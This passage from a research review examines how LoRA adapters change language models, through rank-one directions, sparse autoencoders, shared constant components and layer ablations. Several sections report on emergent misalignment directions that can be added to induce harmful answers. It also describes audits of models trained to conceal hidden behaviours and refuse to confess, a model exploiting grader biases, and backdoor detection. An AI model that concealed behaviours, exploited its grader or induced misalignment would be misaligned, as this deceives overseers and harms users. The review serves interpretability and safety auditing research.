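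Attaching the adapter to its base model worked far better. With a small second adapter that prompted it to write, the adapted model recovered 39% to 44% of a document's key instructions, compared with at most 1.5% when it had the wrong adapter. So the weights held much more information than the external reader had extracted, and the base model could use it. The same method recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained only on answers that followed a document, although those adapters gave the model about half the benefit of having the document in its prompt. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) also attached updates to a model and trained it to describe what each update had taught it. On unseen updates, at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. An adapter can evidently change what a model does without making the change easy to describe.

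A more direct test of a pattern found by a classifier is to add it to an adapter. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, did this with rank-1 adapters that each teach an image generator one synthetic face. They used 5,734 of these adapters to fit a direction in adapter weight space for each of several attributes. Moving an adapter along the direction for baldness made the person's hair recede and then disappear, while skin tone and expression stayed the same. Directions that ranked unseen adapters more accurately generally gave cleaner edits. However, the ranking scores may be too high because adapters for the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

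Adding the baldness direction to another adapter has the expected effect, so the direction can be used to edit faces as well as to identify bald ones. But every adapter in the experiment generates a face with the same base model, so this is evidence of transfer between people but not between domains. A comparable experiment for text would estimate a medical direction from adapters trained on several medical datasets and add it to an adapter for an unrelated task. If this improved the model's answers to medical questions more than an equally large random change did, it would show that the direction also works outside the medical adapters it came from.

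## Interpreting single directions inside an adapter

Researchers can also take one adapter and ask what each of its directions responds to. This is easiest at rank 1, where A and B are ambiguous only in scale and sign. A is then a single row, so it turns each token's input x into one number,

a = Ax

which sets how much of B the update adds to the output. One can run the model over a large body of text, record a for every token, collect the passages where it is largest and look for what they have in common. Interpretability researchers study single neurons in the same way.

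Unlike a neuron, the adapter has no nonlinear function to keep many of its values close to zero, so a is almost never zero and can be large, whether positive or negative. A row of A may therefore need two descriptions, one for tokens with large positive values and one for tokens with large negative values, though which of the two is called positive is arbitrary.

### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

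Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied this to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Their adapter has a rank-one update for each of the seven large matrices in each of the 64 layers, which gives 448 numbers per token. Its trainable parameter count is less than 0.03% of the base model's.

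| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares are less precise than they look. The AIME scores are 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so 73% means 8 of the 11 additional problems. But the adapter recovered most of the gain on all three benchmarks, so it is a reasonable place to look for what changed.

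To score interpretability, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 passages on which a direction was most active, and each token's activation. The language model wrote an explanation of at most ten words and then graded how well it fitted. The best grade was for a specific meaning that clearly fitted every example, and the middle grade was for a broad or noisy one that still fitted them all. Directions that seemed to respond to several things got the lowest grade. About 22% of the adapter's directions got the best grade, roughly the same proportion as for neurons in the base model. One direction responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names.

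This is weak evidence that training made the directions meaningful. The activation depends on A and the hidden state, but not on B. A starts out random and may stay close to its starting values. Even a random row of A would respond more to some tokens than to others, because the hidden states already carry information about the text. The study lacks a control in which an untrained adapter is scored the same way. The adapter's directions did respond more often than neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning, which is some indirect evidence that training mattered. The language model also graded its own explanations on the passages it had used to write them, which is easier than predicting where a direction will be active in new text.

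Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all 448 activations together. It had about 2,000 working features, with around 16 active on a typical token. The language model gave the best grade to 62% of the SAE's features, compared with 22% of the single directions. This suggests that a recognisable signal is often spread over several layers and matrices, so one row of A is not the best unit to interpret. But an SAE is trained to produce features that are rarely active, which makes them easier to label whether or not they matter. One feature responded to the formula for the volume of a sphere, and another to the word "is" in mathematical definitions. Both have clear labels but explain little about why the model became better at reasoning.

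To find out which parts of the adapter matter, the researchers switched some of them off. Without the attention updates, the model kept 50% of the adapter's gain on AIME, 87% on MATH500 and 28% on GPQA-Diamond. Without the feed-forward updates, it kept 13% on MATH500 and 17% on GPQA-Diamond, and did worse than the base model on AIME. The feed-forward updates therefore seem more important, at least for mathematics; on GPQA-Diamond, the two versions differ by only two questions out of 198. The experiment doesn't show how well either set of updates would do if trained alone, because the two sets had adapted to each other during training.

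They also tried to steer the model by adding single adapter directions to its activations, but the results were inconclusive. The additions had to be more than 50 times their normal size to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack, repeatedly writing "Wait". So there is some evidence of what these directions respond to, but little evidence of how each one affects the model. The passages all came from the training data, so they don't test whether a direction keeps its meaning in another domain.

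### A misalignment direction that carries over

Research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, provides better evidence about effects. They fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues later got the same result with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Because the behaviour spreads to new domains, one can ask whether the same direction causes it each time. In these studies, a judge model rates each answer for alignment and coherence, and coherent answers with very low alignment scores count as misaligned.

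Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that nine rank-one adapters were enough to produce the phenomenon in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used the adapters' activations to separate the adapters that contributed to misalignment in general from those specific to the training topic. To test transfer, however, they used a direction in the hidden states, the difference between the average hidden states with and without misalignment.

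*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that removing this direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data with different LoRA set-ups reduced misalignment by 90% and 78%. Directions computed separately for each fine-tune had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers.

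This is the most direct evidence so far that a direction transfers, because a direction found in one fine-tune had the same effect on behaviour in others. But that direction is not in A or B. Its cosine with the output direction of a rank-one adapter was only 0.04, so about 0.2% of the squared length of the adapter's output lies along it. When the researchers removed the direction from the adapter's update, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. Most of the adapter's effect on behaviour must therefore reach the shared direction indirectly, through later layers.

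Two adapters could therefore write quite different vectors and still cause the same misalignment. Ying and colleagues' brain-encoding adapters behaved similarly: their updates were almost perpendicular, but the effects became more alike over successive layers. The transferable part seems to be a feature of the base model that several adapters can activate. All of these models were fine-tuned from one checkpoint, so the result does not show that the direction would work in a model with different pretraining.

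### Finding the direction before fine-tuning

If the feature belongs to the base model, it should be possible to find it without an adapter. To test this, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in hidden states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences for each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports). The subspaces spanned by each domain's directions had an average overlap of 0.51, against a chance level of 0.0008.

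Nadaf then intervened on the shared subspace at different points:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the hidden states | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added to the hidden states | up to 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size to the original model caused no misalignment. The subspace therefore has a causal effect, and it existed before any of the adapters.

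It is less clear how specific the effect is. The model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow task of giving reckless advice, and its adherence fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf measured adherence on the same alignment scale as misalignment, so we can't tell whether the model lost only its general misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all. The random control removed the same number of directions but did not match how much of the hidden state they carried. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that, for reasoning adapters, removing random directions with equal energy often worked nearly as well as removing the shared ones.

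Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, reduced misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues obtained much larger reductions with a direction taken from an already misaligned model. A direction from the base model may miss changes that fine-tuning makes elsewhere, although the two studies also differ in the exact intervention.

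The subspace accounted for only 0.3% of the squared size of the weight changes in three published adapters, and deleting that part did not selectively reduce misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during training made almost no difference either, with misalignment at 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Both interventions used a simple method to convert the subspace from hidden states into weights, so a better method might still work. But the results are consistent with the cosine of 0.04 in the earlier study, and they suggest that the vectors an adapter writes may not be enough to explain what it has learned.

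### Shared components and partly shared directions

Another way to look for a common mechanism is to find which parts of the model carry the misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports data. They examined attention heads, the units in an attention block that each select which earlier tokens to draw information from. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the hidden state towards that fine-tune's misalignment direction.

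Out of 368 heads, three were among the top five for all three fine-tunes. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

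They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another, and measured how strongly the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. On average, a head's output from another domain restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. The medical heads' outputs worked least well in the financial model, while the financial heads' outputs could fully replace the medical model's own.

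These heads are evidently partly interchangeable, but the test has weaknesses. It used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers came from the medical model. All three runs had the same seed, so the adapters may have started from the same A, which was enough to make adapters look alike in other studies. A head's output also depends on the layers below it, so the test doesn't show that the adapters update that head in similar ways. Ranking the heads for a harmless fine-tune would help show whether these three have a special role in misalignment or are just involved in many kinds of fine-tuning.

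*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a related experiment on the base model's weights. Researchers identified weights using one harmful domain and deleted them before fine-tuning, which often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on a different domain. This is further evidence that the common element lies in the base model.

The strongest evidence against one universal direction comes from a larger model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from a band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a direction taken from a model fine-tuned on insecure code did not reduce them.

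They also compared the directions from four kinds of training data, using a whitened cosine. Whitening rescales the hidden states to vary equally in all directions, so that a few high-variance directions don't make everything look similar. The whitened cosine was 0.27 between code and medicine, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. For finance and sports, it was 0.04, compared with an ordinary cosine of 0.57. The direction was fairly stable across training seeds, much more so than across domains. Directions from different seeds on the same insecure code had whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

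Some of the high cosines that Soligo and colleagues reported could therefore come from variation that all hidden states share. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Nadaf removed the component common to three published adapters and still found a similarity of 0.90 in how they shifted the hidden states, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Whitening also doesn't show whether a direction will have the same effect elsewhere. Testing that requires an intervention.

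The two transfer tests used different setups, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Soligo and colleagues moved a direction between LoRA fine-tunes of one 14-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt used a 32-billion-parameter model and moved a direction from a LoRA fine-tune on code to a full fine-tune on medical advice. Any of these differences could explain why the second transfer failed. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat the second test between two LoRA adapters, one trained on code and the other on medical advice.

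A direction that changes one model's behavior may not change another's, because its effect depends on how the rest of the model processes it. Drake and Eberstadt added the insecure-code direction to models that shared only their pretraining with its source. On average, 2.83% of these models' answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In the original instruction-tuned model, the same direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A direction built from that model's own hidden states, using prompts rather than misaligned fine-tunes, produced 11.5% misaligned answers at the same strength.

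### What rank-one adapters may exaggerate

Researchers choose rank 1 because it is easy to interpret, but rank can also affect what the adapter learns. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of several ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers. The cosine similarity between the change in hidden states and the misalignment direction also fell, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64.

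A possible explanation is that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so it uses a general direction already in the model. Adapters with more capacity can learn to write insecure code without changing as much else. If this explanation is right, rank-one adapters would make general, transferable directions look more important than they are in ordinary fine-tuning.

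This result may not generalise far. The ranks were compared with a single seed, and the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss, so rank was not the only difference. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment was low at every rank. For bad medical advice, misalignment was common after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Still, a finding about a rank-one adapter needs checking at the ranks people use, where the median is 16.

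The evidence about how the direction forms during training is weaker than the evidence about its effect. Turner and colleagues reported that a rank-one adapter's vectors turn sharply at about the time misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each checkpoint, they took the vectors from five steps earlier and five steps later, subtracted the current vector from each, and computed the cosine between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses.

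They saw a spike in the first phase, around step 200, but not in the later phases. Yet the model could become misaligned again in the third phase, once they had corrected a flaw in the data. The safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones, which had made the model seem resistant to a second round of misalignment. The comparison has no repeated seeds or significance tests, but it shows that a sharp turn in the weights during one run is not a reliable sign of misalignment in other runs.

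### Auditing an adapter through its strongest direction

Instead of training a rank-one adapter, researchers can apply singular value decomposition to a higher-rank adapter and keep only the largest singular value and its pair of directions for each updated matrix. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses this method to look for behaviours that a fine-tuned model is trained to conceal. Its test set, AuditBench, has 56 fine-tuned models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from a particular company.

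AuditBench used LoRA to teach models the behaviours, either through documents that describe the behaviour or through transcripts that demonstrate it, and then trained the models not to confess. The auditors noticed that many updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm of the update divided by the square of its largest singular value, so a value close to 1 means that one direction dominates. The auditors guessed that this direction might hold the hidden behaviour, while weaker ones might hold the effect of the training against confession.

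After cutting every update to rank 1, they asked each model 15 general questions about its possible quirks. Another language model read the answers and proposed ten hidden behaviours, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts, which is no better than ordinary questioning.

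The auditors acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to put separate behaviours into separate singular components. The experiment doesn't test the idea directly, because truncation also makes the update smaller, and that alone could weaken the training against confession if that training was more fragile. Scaling the whole update down by the same amount would test this, and so would keeping only the second component and checking whether the model becomes more secretive.

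The gap between the two groups may also have little to do with their weights. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on transcripts 10.5%. A model may report its own behaviour more easily if it was trained on a description of that behaviour. The paper's second method, adversarial decoding, supports this explanation. It amplifies differences between two models' output probabilities without examining their weights, and it performed about as well as the first method.

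The method struggled with a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that graded its answers. The audit identified none of these biases with rank-1 updates, and three with updates of rank 2 or 3. One direction per matrix may be enough to bring out one dominant behaviour, but that doesn't show that each direction holds one behaviour.

*Watch the Weights* uses the leading singular vectors of the weight change as detectors. It compares a model's activations with these vectors and flags inputs that match unusually well. On models with backdoors, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. It also detected questions about topics that a model had been trained to forget, with up to 95% accuracy. Steering along these directions could recover some of the forgotten information, which is evidence that they affect the model's behavior as well as carry meaning.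 But each direction was used only in the model it came from, so the results do not show that it would work in another.

### Adapter features and the base model's dictionary

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports that an SAE trained on the base model cannot describe much of what adapters do in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. It should be able to if adapters mostly activate features the base model already has. The study trained adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 instruction-answer pairs, recorded the difference between the adapted and original hidden states at six layers, and trained a new SAE on these differences. It then compared the new SAE's feature directions with those of Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for the base model.

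Each dictionary has 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. For every direction in the new dictionary, Prasanth K found the most similar direction in Gemma Scope. The cosine similarities of these best matches averaged about 0.071. Prasanth K describes this as slightly above the roughly 0 expected for random vectors, and concludes that the alignment is weak but real.

Zero is the wrong baseline, because it is the average cosine between two random vectors, not the best of 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of

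1/√3584 ≈ 0.0167

and is close to normally distributed. The largest of 16,384 such values is on average almost four standard deviations above zero, or between 0.066 and 0.067. The median of the largest value is about 0.066, and the medians in the study range from 0.0655 to 0.0671. A typical feature in the new dictionary is therefore no closer to the base model's features than a random direction would be. The slightly higher average may come from the small number of features, less than 1%, with cosines above 0.3.

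The same problem affects the comparison of subspaces. Prasanth K took the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of about 74 degrees between the two subspaces, which is close to the average of about 77 degrees expected for two random 256-dimensional subspaces of this space.

These chance-level results could be even stronger evidence that adapters create new features, but they would also appear if much of the new dictionary had hardly been trained. SAE directions start out random, and a direction whose feature is rarely active may stay close to its starting value. The averages cover all 16,384 directions, including any that never became useful. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would show how much similarity to expect between good dictionaries, and Prasanth K lists the lack of this baseline as a limitation.

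The comparison also misses features that the adapter weakens. Suppose the base model represents a token with 5 units of a feature g, and the adapter reduces this to 2. The difference in hidden states is −3g. It lies along a direction in the base dictionary, but its cosine with g is −1, and the study uses only the largest positive cosine. An SAE with nonnegative coefficients can't use g to reconstruct this difference either.

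This helps explain why Gemma Scope rebuilt the differences so poorly. Its error was larger than the difference at every layer and rank, so predicting zero would have been better. Gemma Scope learned to rebuild whole hidden states, including their average, and a difference between two of them is a different kind of input. The new SAEs had errors 46% to 86% lower on held-out text, which shows that the differences have some regular structure. Part of that structure may be a constant shift, which an SAE can store in its offset without learning any features. A fairer test would apply Gemma Scope to the original and adapted hidden states separately and compare the coefficients.

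Even a good dictionary of these differences would not be a dictionary of A and B. The study treats the difference in hidden states as equal to BAx, but this is not true in a model with adapters in many layers. Let h be the original hidden state entering a layer and δ the change that has already built up. If F is what the frozen layer adds and F′ what the adapted layer adds, the change after the layer is

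δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + [F′(h + δ) − F(h + δ)]

The first term is the change from earlier layers, the second is the frozen layer's response to that change, and only the third comes from this layer's adapter. The adapters cover the query, key, value and output matrices, and changes to queries and keys alter which tokens the model attends to, so the third term is not simply BAx. For the rank-4 adapter, the average size of the difference grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38, so a large part of the difference in later layers does not come from any single pair of A and B.

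The study used one seed and one dataset, so it can't show which features recur across runs or domains. Prasanth K also reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, although training had roughly halved the loss. Prasanth K therefore couldn't test whether steering along the new features changes behaviour, and names this as the study's main limitation.

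## Intervention experiments on what the update does

Researchers can test whether an adapted model depends on a direction by keeping, deleting or replacing part of a trained update and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Labelling the direction or comparing it with a dictionary of features doesn't show this. In the most extensive experiments of this kind, Gröger and colleagues studied how much of an adapter's effect depends on the input, using 18 language models with up to 27 billion parameters.

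### The part that is the same for every input

Let z be the vector that enters an adapted matrix, and let μ be its average over the inputs for a task. Because ΔW is linear,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is one fixed vector, the shared component. The term ΔW(z − μ) varies with the input and averages to zero. This is the only way to split ΔWz into a constant and a part that averages to zero, because the constant has to equal the average of ΔWz. The average squared sizes also add up:

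E‖ΔWz‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + E‖ΔW(z − μ)‖²

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, 2(ΔWμ)ᵀE[ΔW(z − μ)], which is zero because z − μ averages to zero. One can therefore state what share of the update's energy is in the shared component.

The rank-1 adapter from the first toy example has A = (1, 1, 0), B = (0, 0.5, −1) and a scaling factor of 2. If its only inputs are (3, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 7), it adds (0, 4, −8) for the first and nothing for the second. The average input is (2, 0, 6), so the shared component is (0, 2, −4). The input-specific part is (0, 2, −4) for the first input and (0, −2, 4) for the second, so the shared and input-specific parts each have half the energy.

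Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 17 tasks, such as classifying news articles and answering science questions, and on nine behaviours. Four of the behaviours were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and three were transformations, such as repeating the input. The other two, a cipher and a lookup table that assigned a word to each first letter, were arbitrary mappings that a model could learn only from the adapter's training data.

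They estimated μ at the last token of the prompt, using inputs that the adapter had not seen. They then tested two altered versions of each model, one that added only ΔWμ at every token and one that subtracted ΔWμ from the adapter's output. The table shows how much of the adapter's gain over the base model remained in each version.

| What the adapter learned | Only the shared component | Shared component removed |
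|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings | 74% | 26% |

On the 17 tasks, the base models averaged 62.0% accuracy and the adapted models 74.5%, so keeping 85% of the gain means an accuracy of about 72.6%, and keeping 61% means about 69.6%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either part of the update can produce much of the same gain without the other. The shared component is therefore nearly sufficient for these tasks but not strictly necessary. The models depend on it more for traits. For the mappings, the shared component kept 84% of the gain on the cipher but only 64% on the lookup table, the lowest figure for any of the 26 benchmarks.

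How much of the task gain is lost when the shared component is removed depends on the method. Since μ comes from the last token, subtracting ΔWμ at earlier tokens, where the average input is different, can introduce an error instead of removing a constant. When Gröger and colleagues estimated a separate average for the earlier tokens and subtracted each average only where it applied, the models kept 84% of the gain. Deleting the adapter's entire output along the shared direction left 75%. So with separate averages, removing the constant part reduces the gain no more than removing the part that varies.

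The ranking even reverses if μ is averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The shared component alone then kept 70% of the gain, and removing it left 93%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the constant added at the last token is the one that matters. This is plausible, because they also found that on six benchmarks, an adapter active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of its gain, compared with 12% for one active only while the model wrote its answer. Still, whether the 17 tasks support the claim that adapters rely mainly on a constant depends on which constant is used.

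The size of the shared component is weaker evidence. It held 89% of the energy of the adapters' output on the tasks, and the changes to the hidden states had an average cosine of 0.91 with their own mean. But an untrained adapter with random weights reached 0.84, probably because the hidden states at the end of similar prompts have a large average, which almost any linear map will carry through to its output. The changes therefore point in nearly the same direction mostly because of the inputs, although training determines which direction that is.

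### Replacing the adapter with constant vectors

If a constant is enough, one can train it directly. Gröger and colleagues did this with a shift adapter, which learns one vector per layer and adds it to every token's hidden state. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Mean accuracy across the 18 models and 17 tasks was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 with the base model.

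The two methods also seem to do much the same thing. The shared component of the LoRA adapters had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained shift, compared with 0.06 for random adapters. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method solved, the other method also solved 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance. The overlap was just as high between two LoRA runs with different seeds.

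A constant vector can still affect different inputs differently, because the later layers process it together with the rest of the hidden state. But those layers are frozen, so every difference between the model's answers to two inputs comes from the base model's computation. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the ability to do these tasks and that adaptation only has to put it into the right state.

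A successful shift does not by itself prove that the model already had the ability, because constant vectors can also store new information. Shift adapters trained on random tables of words could hold about 200 entries. Generalisation from a few examples is better evidence. With 32 training examples, shift adapters achieved 83% of their full gain on traits and 92% on transformations, tested on inputs they had not seen. When trained on eight of the 26 entries in the lookup table, they correctly answered 28% of the questions about those entries and 0.1% of the others. The adapters had to memorise the table, but the model could evidently already speak French, since 32 examples are too few to teach it.

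LoRA outperforms the shift adapter when there is more to memorise. With a table of 500 entries, LoRA recalled about 95% of them, while the shift adapter recalled only 115 entries. The shared component of the LoRA adapter kept just 14% of the adapter's gain, compared with 76% for a table of 100 entries, so most of the additional content must be in the input-specific part.

The 17 tasks may favour the shift adapter because they leave little for a larger adapter to learn. Training lasted only about 500 steps, with four examples per step by default. Increasing LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.003, and full fine-tuning reached 0.718, lower than either adapter. With much more data, the input-specific part could matter more. However, low rank doesn't seem to explain the results. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without a rank limit, the shared component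 held even more of the energy (95%), although it kept less of the gain on traits (69%, compared with 87% for LoRA in the same comparison).

On average, the shift does not carry over to other tasks. It raised accuracy by 12.4 points on the task it was trained for and lowered it by an average of 0.4 points on the other 16. A random vector of the same size lowered accuracy on those 16 tasks by the same amount. The average may hide some transfer between similar tasks, such as the easy and hard versions of one science test, but it rules out all these adapters having learned one general direction for answering questions well.

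A LoRA adapter's shared component can change in a new domain because it depends on the average input. If the average changes from μ to μ′, the shared component changes from ΔWμ to ΔWμ′. In the toy example, a domain with an average input of (−2, 0, 6) would change the shared component to (0, −2, 4), the exact opposite of its original value. A shift adapter would add the same vector in both domains. Two adapters that perform equally well where they were trained could therefore perform quite differently elsewhere. Gröger and colleagues tested on new examples from the same benchmarks, so their results don't show which adapter would transfer better.

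A large shared component also makes A harder to interpret. The labels Ward and colleagues give their rank-one directions describe how the response, Ax, varies between tokens. If the average response, Aμ, produces most of the improvement, an accurate label can still leave out the adapter's main effect.

### The mean hidden state in input-weighted comparisons

The same issue may affect the agreement between Du and colleagues' input-weighted matrices, BAΣ^(1/2), because they computed Σ without subtracting the mean hidden state. It can be written as

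Σ = C + μμᵀ

where C is the covariance. A large mean can therefore dominate the weighting.

Suppose that a layer has two independent input features, each with variance 1, and that the first has a mean of 3 and the second a mean of 0. Then Σ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Consider two adapters with B = 1 and

A₁ = (1, 1) and A₂ = (1, −1)

These rows are perpendicular, and the adapters respond in opposite ways to the second feature. After weighting, the rows become (3.16, 1) and (3.16, −1), and their overlap is 0.67. If we weight by C instead, the overlap is 0, so all of the apparent agreement comes from the mean.

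The mean probably explains only part of Du and colleagues' result. If the mean made any two updates look alike, their control with random input directions would have scored much higher. But training can turn adapters towards any direction in which the hidden states are large, including the mean, and the random control can't rule this out.

A shared response to the mean could explain why Du and colleagues' adapters agree closely in the early layers, even across tasks. In Gröger and colleagues' adapters, the shared component accounted for more than 99% of the energy in the first tenth of the layers and between 84% and 92% in the last tenth. The mean could also partly explain why adapters for the same task agree more, since prompts with the same instruction are likely to have similar average hidden states.

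This is still an inference, but we could easily test it by repeating the comparison with C in place of Σ. If the agreement disappeared, we would know that the adapters share a response to the typical prompt rather than to a feature that distinguishes one input from another.

### New directions for word senses

In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a business or the side of a river. LoRA often improves performance in the training domain but makes the model generalise less well to other domains. The researchers asked whether this happens because LoRA creates new directions that separate the meanings or because it reshapes existing ones.

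Suppose the hidden states for the two meanings of "bank" are mixed in the base model but form two groups along some direction in the adapted model. That direction counts as new. If the base model already had two groups and the adapter only moved them further apart, the adapter would have reshaped an existing direction.

Wang and colleagues tested accuracy, measured these directions, and used causal localisation to identify the parts of the network that an answer depends on. They found that LoRA had learned new discriminative directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens most important for the task. They call this "subspace extension" and argue that it explains why the adapted models perform well in the training domain but poorly elsewhere. Presumably, a direction learned from one domain's contexts separates the meanings less reliably when the contexts change.

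They then used these findings to modify the adapter, concentrating its capacity in the layers they had identified, encouraging more diversity among its rank components and lightly calibrating the answer tokens. The modified adapter did consistently better both in the training domain and across domains, without a larger training budget.

The result is useful but doesn't clearly support the paper's explanation for weak transfer. The experiment combined three changes, so any of them could have caused the improvement. And if new directions in the middle layers harm transfer, we might expect giving those layers more capacity to make it worse. Perhaps the ordinary adapter transfers poorly because its new directions are too few or too similar, not because they are new. A more direct test would delete the new directions and measure accuracy in both domains. If they are specific to the training domain,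 deleting them should reduce accuracy more there than in the other domain.

### Which layers matter

Another study suggests that the important layers depend on the task. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets: Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming problems and dialogue. They measured how much each block affected the probability of the adapted model's preferred next token by path patching, which replaces one part of a network's computation at a time.

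Feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention blocks for 41.6%, although only the attention blocks had adapters. The frozen feed-forward blocks were responding to changes in what attention passed to them. Within attention, the value matrices had the largest share, about 46%. Examining only the matrices an adapter changes would therefore miss much of how it works.

Zuo and colleagues then selected the seven most important of the model's 24 layers for each of four datasets. They measured the overlap between each pair of selections by dividing the number of layers in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 39.5%, or about four shared layers out of seven, compared with about 18% for random selections. The first three layers were in all four selections. Of the other four layers in each selection, two datasets typically shared about one, and chance alone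 would give 0.8. So the datasets have important early layers in common, but their selections of later layers are close to unrelated.

These rankings may reflect the base model more than the adapters. The score counts any change in probability, whether it helps or not. Scores computed without any adapter also correlated with the scores after training, at 0.63 to 0.89. Selecting layers by the base model's scores still worked well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters in eight of the 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 56.9% for adapters in every layer.

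### How many output directions an adapter needs

Within a single matrix, a few output directions seem to be enough. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) partly trained ordinary adapters for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and extracted a perpendicular basis for the columns of each B. They then continued training while allowing the adapter to write along only two, four or eight of those directions per matrix. In all 12 combinations of model, task and seed, two or four directions did at least as well as eight. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen averaged 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight. With 256 test questions and two seeds, these differences are too small to show that the extra directions are harmful, but those directions evidently add little.

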